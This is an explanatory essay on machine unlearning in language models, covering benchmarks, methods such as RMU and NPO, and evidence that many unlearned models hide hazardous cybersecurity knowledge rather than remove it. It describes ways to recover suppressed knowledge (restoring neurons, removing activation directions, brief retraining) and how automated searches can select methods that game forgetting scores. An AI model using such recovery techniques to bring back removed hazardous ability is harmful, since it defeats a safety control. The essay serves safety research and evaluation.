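# Automated search for machine unlearning methods, and how to tell removed knowledge from hidden knowledge

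## What unlearning is and what has to be shown

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps its other abilities. Interest in it began with privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data erased, and has since spread to copyright and AI safety. In an ordinary database, a record can be found and deleted, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no separate records. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and each fact is spread across many weights that also encode other facts. Developers who want to remove a fact have to change the weights again and then check what the change did.

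An unlearning task starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains material on which it must perform as well as before. Suppose a model has learned a few hundred facts about two imaginary towns, Orrenby and Haldwick, and its developer wants to remove the facts about Orrenby. Those facts form the forget set. The retain set contains the facts about Haldwick and a sample of general text. The developer has to measure performance on both sets, because a model that outputs gibberish would meet the first goal and the unchanged original would meet the second.

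Many methods train the two goals against each other. Training ordinarily lowers a quantity called the loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the right text. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey that covers work up to the middle of 2026, write the common recipe as

minimise L_retain(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

where θ stands for the weights. The minus sign makes training push the loss on the forget set up while it holds the loss on the retain set down, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Too large a λ damages the model generally, and too small a λ leaves the forgetting incomplete. The formula concerns only the probabilities that come out of the model. It has no term for what the weights still hold.

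### Deleting data and taking away an ability

The older purpose of unlearning is to delete the influence of particular training data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and authors and publishers have gone to court over copyrighted text in training sets. This goal can be stated exactly. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, and A(D) the model that the training procedure A produces from D. The unlearned model should match A(D \ F), the model that the same procedure would have produced without F. Because training is partly random, exact unlearning means producing every possible model with the same probability as retraining does. Researchers also use a looser version, in which, for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set is at most e^ε times the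 probability that retraining does, plus a small δ.

Retraining from scratch without F is the obvious way to meet the standard, but *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls it too costly to be practical, especially when deletion requests keep arriving. An older scheme, SISA, divides the training data into parts and saves intermediate copies of the model, so that a deletion requires only partial retraining. Shankar and colleagues judge its overhead prohibitive at the scale of large language models. Nearly all unlearning methods for these models are therefore approximate, and researchers judge them against retraining.

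A model that does as badly as possible on the forget set fails this yardstick, because a model that had never read about Orrenby would still guess correctly that the town has streets. Lee and colleagues build a privacy measure on this point. A membership inference attack uses the model's loss on a text to try to determine whether the text was in the training data. An unusually low loss reveals that it was, and so does an unusually high one, since a model that had never seen the text would assign it a higher probability. They call pushing the loss too high over-unlearning.

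The other purpose is to remove a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) separate this "capability control" from data removal. They regard privacy and legal compliance as the most viable use of unlearning because it deals with specific, identifiable data points. An ability doesn't correspond to any list of documents. Even after a developer removes particular dangerous facts, they argue, the model may rebuild the ability by recombining harmless knowledge that it had to keep. Much of the dangerous knowledge is also dual-use, so removing it hurts defenders and doctors as well as attackers.

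The retraining standard does not carry over to this case. If a developer retrained a model without the obviously dangerous documents, the new model might still work out the answers from ordinary textbooks. The data would be fully deleted, but the model would still fail as a safety measure. The developer can instead set a target of a low test score on questions about the dangerous subject and an unchanged score on everything else, though this makes the claim of success depend heavily on the test.

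### The main benchmarks

The most widely used test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark* together with an unlearning method called RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing hazardous facts would have helped the people the benchmark is meant to hinder, so the questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge. To check this proxy, Li and colleagues tested one model on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. It scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning,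 which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, at least for that model and that method.

Each question has four options, and the scorer takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. A model that knows nothing about the subject will therefore score about 25% by chance. On a test with five options it would score about 20%, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes for two well-known question sets. The scorer ignores what the model would have written, so a written refusal does not affect the score.

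Raw percentages are misleading because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If it knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Li and colleagues used unlearning to reduce the accuracy of a model called Zephyr-7B on biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. By this formula, the model went from knowing about 52% of the answers to knowing about 8%, a much larger drop than the halving of its raw score. They fairly describe the result as near random, but it is not quite random, because a pure guesser's score on a thousand questions would have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points around 25%. A score well below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can avoid the right answer that consistently only if something in it still distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones.

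For the retain side, Li and colleagues use MMLU, a general test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. It too has four options per question. They also measured conversational fluency with MT-Bench. Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell only slightly after unlearning, from 58.1% to 57.1%. Its scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but those in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set, fell sharply. If one subject out of 57 lost thirty points, an equally weighted average would fall by only about half a point. A steady MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that the model kept knowledge closely related to the forget set, where damage is most likely.

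WMDP has no retrained model to compare with, but the benchmark TOFU does, because it uses fictitious people. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each, and fine-tuned models on them (that is, gave finished models some further training). The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the others. Because nobody else has written about these authors, the fine-tuning data is the only source of the knowledge, and training a second model on the retained authors alone takes little compute. This second model is the standard for the unlearned model. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute the probability each model assigns to several wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in the two models.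 They also measure three kinds of retained knowledge at increasing distance from the forget set: the other invented authors, real authors, and facts about the world. None of the unlearning methods they tried was effective. Even if one had passed, the test could have missed a difference between the two sets of answer probabilities.

MUSE tests unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It scores an unlearned model on six criteria. Three reflect what people whose data is at stake want, which is that the model doesn't reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or show signs of having been trained on it. The other three reflect what the company running the model wants, which is that the model stays useful, even after large deletions and after many deletions in a row. Most of the eight methods tested reduced reproduction and question-answering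 to some degree, but only one avoided severely leaking that the text had been in the training data.

In TOFU and MUSE, the experimenters first teach the model something and then try to remove it. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues, points out that models tend to lose recently acquired knowledge whenever they receive further training of any sort, so some of the apparent unlearning may be ordinary forgetting. *RWKU* (2024) avoids this problem by targeting knowledge that models already have from their original training. Its targets are 200 famous people, and it tests what the model still knows about them with 13,131 probes, some of which are adversarial prompts written to draw the knowledge out. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses RWKU in a typical way. It starts from models as their makers released them and scores them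 on facts about the target, facts about related people whom the model should still know, and general ability on MMLU and two other tests. *RepSelect* (2026) takes the first ten people on the list as the forget set and the next ten as the retain set, so the two sets differ in little besides whom they are about. RWKU lacks an exact standard of comparison, because nobody can retrain a large model on a web from which one celebrity is missing.

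### Removal, suppression and the levels between

Except for comparisons with a retrained model, all of these scores measure whether the model produces the knowledge when a tester asks for it. A low score can result from either removal or suppression. Removal means that the knowledge is no longer in the weights, so recovering it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Suppression, or hiding, means that the model stops showing the knowledge under ordinary testing even though it is still in the weights.

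The distinction is testable because it depends on how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge. Nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether the facts about Orrenby are still there, but an experimenter can compare the unlearned model with a second model that was never trained on anything about the town. The experimenter briefly retrains both on half of the facts and tests them on the other half. If the facts are independent of one another, the retraining won't improve the second model's answers about the other half. If it does improve the unlearned model's answers, that model still contained those facts before the retraining.

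Shankar and colleagues sort the outcomes more finely, into three levels. In *behavioural suppression*, the model no longer produces the forgotten material in response to ordinary prompts, but the material may remain in the weights and return under unusual prompts. In *representation-level attenuation*, the patterns of activity that carry the knowledge from layer to layer are weaker, but a determined effort may still recover part of it. In *true forgetting*, the model is equivalent, both internally and in its answers, to one trained from scratch without the forget set. They conclude that no family of methods in their survey reaches the third level, and that most gradient-based methods, as in the formula above, stay at the first.

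The top level uses the data-deletion standard of equivalence to a retrained model, but for a dangerous ability there may be no such model. The middle level is vague because the survey does not say how weak a trace has to be. Measuring how much effort recovery takes helps with both problems. A suppressed fact comes back with a clever prompt or a little retraining, a weakened one takes more effort, and a removed one takes as much as teaching it for the first time. On that reading, the three levels are regions of one scale. Barez and colleagues similarly criticize the law for treating deletion as a yes-or-no matter when it is technically a matter of degree.

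Ren and colleagues use nearly the same words differently, to classify methods by their intended effect. Removal-intended methods try to erase the knowledge, while suppression-intended methods leave it in place and control the output. A method's actual effect can differ from the intended one, and their review concludes that the main family of removal-intended methods mostly suppresses knowledge in practice.

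### Who has access to the model

Whether suppression is good enough depends on what people can do to the model. Users of a hosted model, which runs on its owner's computers, can only send it text and read its replies. Suppression works against casual users of this kind, but Shankar and colleagues consider it insufficient against someone willing to search systematically for prompts that bring the knowledge out.

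Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. This changes the model's weights, even though customers can do it only through the company's interface, and retraining tends to bring suppressed knowledge back. Li and colleagues suggest that the company can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, immediately before putting the model into service. This is reasonable as long as the company unlearns again after every round of fine-tuning and doing so does not damage the fine-tuned performance the customer paid for.

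Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer intervene. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model, study its internal activity or edit it directly. Li and colleagues say that their work does not deal with relearning in open models. Shankar and colleagues argue that only true forgetting gives any protection here, since an attacker with the weights can recover whatever they contain. Their classes of attacker fit these three situations only roughly. They define the middle class of attacker by what it knows about the model's design, yet they list retraining among its attacks, which requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service.

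The two surveys give opposite advice about which uses need removal. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only control of the output. In Shankar and colleagues' table, hazardous knowledge needs true forgetting, while copyrighted text needs only suppression, since the fear is that the model will reproduce it word for word. Much of the conflict disappears once we consider who has access to the weights. A company can reasonably treat harmful knowledge as a matter of output if it never releases its weights, but not if it publishes them.

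### Whether suppression could be enough

Ren and colleagues argue that suppression can be enough in practice. If a model no longer reproduces the material when people actually use it, the operator's need is met, and the operator may even prefer a method that aims only for suppression. This argument has some merit, since an airline that wants its chatbot to stop quoting an old fare policy doesn't care whether the weights still encode that policy.

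However, suppression tends to fail when somebody modifies the model, whether to attack it or to maintain it. The same review lists ordinary maintenance that may undo unlearning: further training to make the model behave well, adaptation to a new task, and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability that unlearning with RMU had seemed to remove. Suppression that survived all these changes would be enough for many purposes, but showing that it survives means modifying the model and checking what returns, which is much the same test that removal has to pass.

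### Searching for a better score

The simplest way to search for a better method is hill-climbing, which means proposing a change, scoring it, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. It doesn't require understanding why a change helped. Researchers already do this on a small scale when they try many settings of a method and report the best one. For example, *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports each method with the configuration that had the highest combined score for forgetting and usefulness. An AI agent that proposes methods, writes the code and reads the scores by itself can repeat the process far more often.

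Goodhart's law says that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise it. Ren and colleagues give a similar warning about unlearning, that heavy reliance on one benchmark may produce models that do well on the test but have not forgotten in any sense that matters outside it. A model that has lost the knowledge and one that merely withholds it can get the same WMDP and MMLU scores, so a search that keeps whatever scores best does not distinguish between them. If hiding knowledge is easier to achieve than removing it, the search will probably find a way to hide it first.

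## How a model can pass a forgetting test and keep the knowledge

An unlearning method trains a model to behave differently when a subject it is meant to forget comes up. The method may disrupt the model's processing of the text, make the right answer improbable, or make the model decline to answer. In all of these cases, the facts can stay in the weights because of how a language model produces an answer.

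A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the token's activations, and a few dozen layers add to this list in turn. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers multiplied by how strongly the neuron is firing. Suppose a model has learned that Orrenby's town hall has a slate roof. When someone asks about the roof, many neurons add patterns that together make "slate" more probable than "thatch" or "copper".

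Removing the fact means removing those contributions. But training can instead leave them in place and add a new contribution that outweighs or cancels them, and the test score can be the same either way.

### Scrambling the topic with RMU

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, and it works on the activations. The experimenter picks one layer, usually an early one, and a random direction u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout training. Let h(t) be the activations at that layer for token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) the activations for the same token in an untouched copy of the original. RMU minimises

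L = mean over forget text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

The forget term pulls the activations on forget text towards one arbitrary point, c·u. The direction u has no meaning in the later layers, and the scaling factor c is usually large enough to move the activations well outside their normal range. If training reduced this term to zero, every token in every text about Orrenby would have identical activations at that layer, and the later layers could not distinguish a question about the roof from one about the river. The retain term keeps the activations on other text where they were, and α sets its weight.

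Neither term in RMU's loss measures whether the model still contains the facts. RMU usually changes the weights in only three neighbouring layers, ending with the one whose activations it measures. The later layers keep their original weights, including whatever part of the facts those weights encode. Li and colleagues argue that unlearned models are inherently safer because, even if a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) succeeds, they lack the hazardous knowledge. Training on this loss might conceivably produce such a model, but a model can reach a very low loss without losing the facts.

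The easiest way to make both terms small is probably to build a detector. Some neurons learn to fire strongly on text about the forgotten topic and to stay quiet otherwise. When they fire, they add a large vector that pushes the activations towards the target c·u, so the activations land near the target on forget text and barely change on retain text. The result is what security researchers call a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger, which here is the topic. Nobody planned the backdoor, and it doesn't involve any intention by the model to hide what it knows.

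The large vector scrambles the answer partly because most current models rescale the activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. Suppose the original activations have size 10 and the detector adds a vector of size 100 at right angles to them. The total then has a size of about 100.5, and after rescaling, the original signal is about a tenth as strong as it was. The later layers receive mostly noise, with a faint trace of the question. If someone switches off the detector, these layers receive the original signal again and can process it as they did before unlearning.

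### Pushing the answer down with gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent works on the output. Ordinary training raises the probability of the text in the training data, and gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set by minimising

L_GA = mean over forget set of log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the question x. Developers rarely use it alone, since it quickly ruins a model. They combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, which gives the formula with λ in the previous section. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* calls this combination Gradient Difference and describes it as very common in the unlearning literature.

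The damage occurs because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so training has no endpoint. A model gives each token a raw score before computing probabilities, and gradient ascent pushes on the right token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.999 when p is 0.001. By the time the model has stopped giving the answer, training pushes about ten times as hard as at the start.

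Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adds a brake. It compares the current probability with the probability p₀ that the original model gave to the same answer, and minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) · mean over forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = p/p₀. At the start, r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and NPO has the same gradient as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 0.02 once the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, so NPO has almost stopped lowering it. As β approaches zero, the multiplier shrinks more slowly as p falls, and NPO approaches gradient ascent. A variant called SimNPO doesn't use the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer instead.

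The brake limits the damage to the rest of the model, but it does not make removal more likely. Both objectives depend only on the probability of the answer, and a model can compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. Suppose the middle layers give "slate" a raw score 6 points above those of three other roofing materials, which makes its probability about 99% among the four. Erasing the fact would remove the 6-point lead and lower the probability to 25%, but so would keeping the lead and adding −6 to the score near the output. Adding −9 would lower the probability to under 2%, which gives a lower gradient ascent loss than erasing the fact.

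The negative contribution can come from neurons trained to block the answer. A blocking neuron fires in response to the question about the roof, and the pattern it adds makes "slate" less likely. The neurons that supplied the fact can keep working as before. Training may well produce blocking more easily than erasure, because a few neurons close to the output can offset contributions that many neurons made in earlier layers. Blocking is also easier to undo, since further training only has to weaken the block, not teach the fact again.

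Training can also hide a right answer by making the wrong ones more probable. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* includes a method called Random Incorrect Answer, which turns each wrong option of a multiple-choice question into a plain statement and trains the model on it in the ordinary way. If the right answer to a question about a roof is "slate", the model is trained on separate statements that the roof is thatch, copper and tile. If this training goes too far, all three wrong materials become more probable than "slate", and accuracy drops below chance. Heavy gradient ascent can have the same effect. A score below chance shows that the knowledge is hidden rather than removed, but an experimenter can easily miss this sign by stopping the training when the score reaches chance (25%).

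### Training the model to decline

A developer can also use ordinary training on questions about Orrenby paired with answers that say "I don't know." This changes how the model's reply begins, and the rest of the reply follows from its opening words. The model can then easily pass a test that counts how often it writes the forgotten fact. It does less well on WMDP, where written refusals don't affect the score.

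Some refusal-style methods act inside the model instead. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* introduces LUNAR, which redirects the activations on forgotten material to regions that express an inability to answer. RMU also redirects these activations, but it moves them to a meaningless point and tends to produce gibberish, while LUNAR moves them to a region where the model can already produce a sensible sentence. The stated aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, which is a claim about behaviour. A company that runs a customer chat service may prefer LUNAR because a polite admission of ignorance is better than nonsense.

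An experimenter can check whether refusal is hiding the knowledge. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* uses this finding to test an unlearned model by removing the refusal direction and scoring the model on WMDP's biology questions again. If the score rises, refusal was hiding the knowledge. If it doesn't, the knowledge may be gone, or another mechanism may be hiding it, such as a blocking neuron unrelated to refusal. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that changing the questions can also expose hidden knowledge.

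### What Shone and Dunlap found in 23 unlearned models

The objectives only show which outcomes training allows, not which one occurred in a particular model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers still have a limited understanding of how erasure works mechanically. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap took publicly available models from which others had tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original version. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published it on the company's Alignment Science blog on 23 November 2026. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

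Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes 23 models that had undergone unlearning and were tested on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. On the standard test, the unlearning seemed to have worked, because accuracy had dropped towards chance while general performance held up.

Shone and Dunlap then changed the scoring. They dropped the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. The probability of an answer made of several tokens is

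p(answer | question) = p(w₁ | question) · p(w₂ | question, w₁) · p(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) · …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are its tokens. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still came first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

The two kinds of scoring can disagree because, to give the right letter, the model must both identify the answer and match it to its label. Unlearning can lower the letter score by disrupting only the matching. Ranking the texts is also less sensitive to noise that affects all the options alike. If unlearning made all four answers a thousand times less probable, the correct one would still rank first.

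The figure of 14 could be too high because the correct option may be the most natural-sounding phrase. In that case, even a model with no knowledge of cybersecurity would rank it first more than a quarter of the time. Scoring a model that never had the knowledge would measure this effect. Several of the 23 models may also share a method, so 14 out of 23 is not the failure rate of unlearning methods in general.

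However, "most" is a stricter standard than it seems. Suppose the original model scores 45% on four-option questions. By the guessing formula in the previous section, it knows about 27% of the answers, so about two in five of its correct answers were lucky guesses. If unlearning removed nothing and the model guessed again on the questions it didn't know, it would get only about 69% of its originally correct answers right again. A model could therefore lose less than half of what it knew and still answer fewer than half of those questions correctly, so the nine models outside the group of 14 may have kept much of their knowledge.

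#### How the models hid the answers

Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism behind unlearning that generalises well to a backdoor. Infobae reports that the methods with the best scores on the standard test worked this way. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer but left the knowledge in place. RMU's two terms should encourage this pattern of a strong effect on the topic and almost none elsewhere.

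With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, by contrast, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then be suppressed near the end, and the damage extended to text unrelated to cybersecurity. (During training, TAR simulates attempts to restore the knowledge, so that the unlearning will withstand them.) 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, attributes the wider damage to the neurons involved, which had already been active on all kinds of text. Unlearning raised their activity by 3 to 50 times, or by hundreds of times in the case of TAR, and raising the activity of such neurons affects every reply.

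The most direct evidence that the knowledge survived comes from an experiment by Shone and Dunlap. In several of the models, they restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the lost answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on which neurons they restored. The experiment worked in only some of the models, and Infobae doesn't report how many answers came back.

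It is much more plausible that these neurons were interfering with knowledge stored elsewhere than that restoring them put the knowledge back. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap's group counted how many neurons they had to disable to make a model lose a single fact. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273. A few dozen neurons would hardly be enough to hold one typical fact, let alone the answers to a range of cybersecurity questions.

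Another experiment avoids the objection because it only removes something from the model. In models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT, the method that Li and colleagues announced when they first released WMDP, questions about cybersecurity shifted the internal activity in one overall direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 凤凰网. Removing a single direction can't teach a model thousands of facts about computer security, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. The starting figures are all below half, so if they cover the same questions as the earlier count, these models kept much of their knowledge even though they were not among the 14.

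#### What the study did not measure

Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is easier than producing it without seeing the options, and a real attack requires many correct steps in a row. The 14 models may therefore be of little use to an attacker as they are. This limits what we can conclude about the danger, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the knowledge is still in the weights.

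The models were also public research versions, not Anthropic's commercial systems, and the questions covered only cybersecurity. Knowledge of biology may be organised differently. The business magazine Inc. Russia points out that the results apply to the models and methods in the study and do not prove that full removal is impossible.

### Why real removal might score worse

Shone and Dunlap also suggest, Infobae reports, that a method that truly erased the dangerous information might not do well on today's tests. Knowledge about hacking may be entangled with other knowledge, meaning that they share parts of the model, so removing it would damage things the developer wanted to keep. A method that hides the knowledge leaves the shared parts alone. If this is right, hiding would score better than removal on the usual tests, whereas the simplest version of the worry about benchmarks is that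 the two would tie.

In Axios' *Machine forgetting* (2024), Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that facts "don't exist in a localized or atomized manner" inside a model. The companion study gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which one neuron fires both on questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". Deleting this neuron to remove knowledge of the tool would also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

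Two unrelated facts share the neuron in this example, but the sharing may be fairly orderly, since the neuron has one job, promoting the name John. The companion study found that a neuron rarely writes two unrelated concepts at once, in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. A careful method could in principle leave the neuron alone and cut the link between the password tool and the name. Disabling the neurons behind a fact can also remove that fact but leave enough related knowledge for a reasonable guess. When the experimenters interfered with the neurons that helped a model recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named another famous Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges.

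Sondej and Yang, in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to put this kind of selectivity into practice. They blame the failures of existing methods on updates that disturb patterns common to many kinds of text. Their method uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to identify these patterns in the activations and gradients. It removes the patterns before calculating each change to the weights, so that the change affects only what is specific to the unlearned facts. They report that Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate on WMDP facts, even after an attack meant to bring the facts back, and that its general performance was not disrupted. If other researchers confirm this, entanglement is an obstacle that better methods can reduce, and removing knowledge need not score much worse than hiding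 it.

The measured damage from removal also depends on which knowledge the retain test covers. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* observes that nobody can list everything a model should keep, because it includes every fact outside the forget set. Forgetting that spreads to related concepts is called over-forgetting, and a benchmark can't distinguish it from success unless it marks the boundary between what to forget and what to keep in fine detail. MMLU would probably miss small losses near that boundary, whether they came from removal or from hiding. A test with many questions on closely related topics would catch more of them. Hiding would lose points on such a test too, because a detector for a dangerous topic will often fire on harmless questions about the same field, as RMU's effect on virology and computer security suggests.

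Apart from collateral damage, hiding may have an advantage because a test can cover facts that are not in the forget set. WMDP includes text for the model to forget and a separate set of test questions, and many of the answers do not appear in that text. Suppose the forget set contains 300 facts about Orrenby and the test covers 100 others. A method that erased only those 300 facts would leave the other 100 intact, and the model would do well on a test it was supposed to fail. A detector that triggered scrambling at any mention of Orrenby would ruin all 100 answers, even though training had never touched those facts, because it responds to the topic.

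This fits Shone and Dunlap's explanation of why methods that generalise look like backdoors, and their view, as reported by Infobae, that a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was not in the data chosen for removal. This matters more for a dangerous ability than for a person's private details or a single copyrighted book, where the developer can list what to remove.

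This suggestion is still a conjecture. Testing it would require comparing the scores of a method shown to remove knowledge with those of methods that hide it. The suggestion is also only about the difficulty of editing a finished model, since a model that had never learned about hacking could score near chance on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and do well on nearly everything else. Shone and Dunlap therefore propose separating dangerous information from the rest during training, so that a developer can remove it later without having to untangle it.

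## Writing the score, and what choosing the highest score selects

An automated search needs a single number to rank its attempts. Unlearning has at least two measures, accuracy on the subject to forget and accuracy on everything else, so whoever sets up the search has to combine them into one score. The formula they choose determines which kinds of bad method can rank highest.

### Putting two accuracies on a common scale

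A simple forget score measures how far accuracy has fallen towards guessing, and a simple retain score measures how much of the other accuracy is left:

F = (base accuracy − new accuracy) / (base accuracy − chance)

R = new retain accuracy / base retain accuracy

"Base" means the model before unlearning. F is 0 for the unchanged model and 1 for a model that guesses. F is also the share of known answers that the model has stopped giving, by the guessing formula in the first section.

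A search can exploit both formulas because F keeps rising when accuracy falls below chance. If base accuracy is 65% and chance is 25%, a model that scores 15% gets F = 1.25, although a score that far below chance suggests hidden knowledge. Capping F at 1 removes the extra reward for scoring below chance. Replacing F with 1 − |new accuracy − chance| / (base accuracy − chance) also penalizes such scores, so the same model gets 0.75.

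R is not corrected for guessing. A ruined model still scores about 25% on a four-option retain test, a large fraction of an ordinary model's score. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) report that Gradient Difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, cut a Llama model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 73% to 27%, but also cut its MMLU score from 65% to 26%. The resulting model does little better than guessing on MMLU, yet its R is 0.40. Correcting R for chance in the same way as F lowers it to about 0.03.

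### Averages, gates and their shortcuts

The usual ways to combine the scores are the arithmetic mean (F + R)/2, the geometric mean √(F·R) and the harmonic mean 2FR/(F + R). To compare them, suppose a model starts with 65% accuracy on the forget side, where chance is 25%, and 60% on the retain side. An erasing method lowers these to 35% and 55%. Retain accuracy falls, possibly because the removed knowledge shares parts of the model with other knowledge. A hiding method lowers them to 27% and 59.5%.

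| Model | F | R | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruined, guesses at everything | 1 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Erasing method | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hiding method | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The arithmetic mean lets a method make up for a low value on one score with a high value on the other. A method that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that ruins the model scores as high as one that removes 42% of the known answers with no damage. Under the geometric mean, a method that does nothing scores 0. One that ruins the model still scores 0.65, but only because R isn't corrected for chance.

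The harmonic mean penalizes imbalance the most of the three, and several recent papers use it for that reason. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses it to combine forgetting, privacy and usefulness so that a method can't make up for a weak result on one with a strong result on another. However, the harmonic mean penalizes weak results only on the measures it includes. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) follows the same evaluation framework, *OpenUnlearning* by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), but leaves privacy out of its overall score. That score would not penalize a method for revealing which texts were in the training data.

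With a gate, the search rejects every method whose R is below some threshold and ranks the rest by F alone. This rules out the ruined model, but it favors methods that let R drop to the threshold if that improves F, because R = 0.99 earns no more than R = 0.95. Methods whose true R is just under the threshold can also pass by luck when the search tries many of them. With a gate at 0.95, the erasing method in the table fails and the hiding method passes.

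The hiding method scores higher than the erasing method on both F and R, so all of these rules rank it first, as would any other formula that rises with both scores.

A relearning test can change the order because it adds information that the two accuracies lack. Suppose the experimenter briefly retrains both models, and forget accuracy rises to 40% for the erasing method and 60% for the hiding method. For simplicity, suppose retain accuracy stays the same. F is now 0.625 for the erasing method and 0.125 for the hiding method, and the geometric means become

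erasing: √(0.625 × 0.917) ≈ 0.76

hiding: √(0.125 × 0.992) ≈ 0.35

The other two means also reverse the order. But if the search ranks methods by the first score and the experimenter retrains only the top-ranked one, the erasing method is eliminated before the retraining test.

### Scores that put ignorance below the top

A good score should be highest for a model that never had the knowledge. Several published scores fail this check, even on benchmarks where such a model exists.

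*BLADE* by Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) introduces an unlearning method and evaluates it on TOFU with a harmonic mean of three numbers: general usefulness, one minus the probability of the true answer, and one minus ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the true one. The paper describes the model retrained without the forgotten authors as an upper bound, but on the smallest forget set that model scores 0.655 and BLADE scores at least 0.800.

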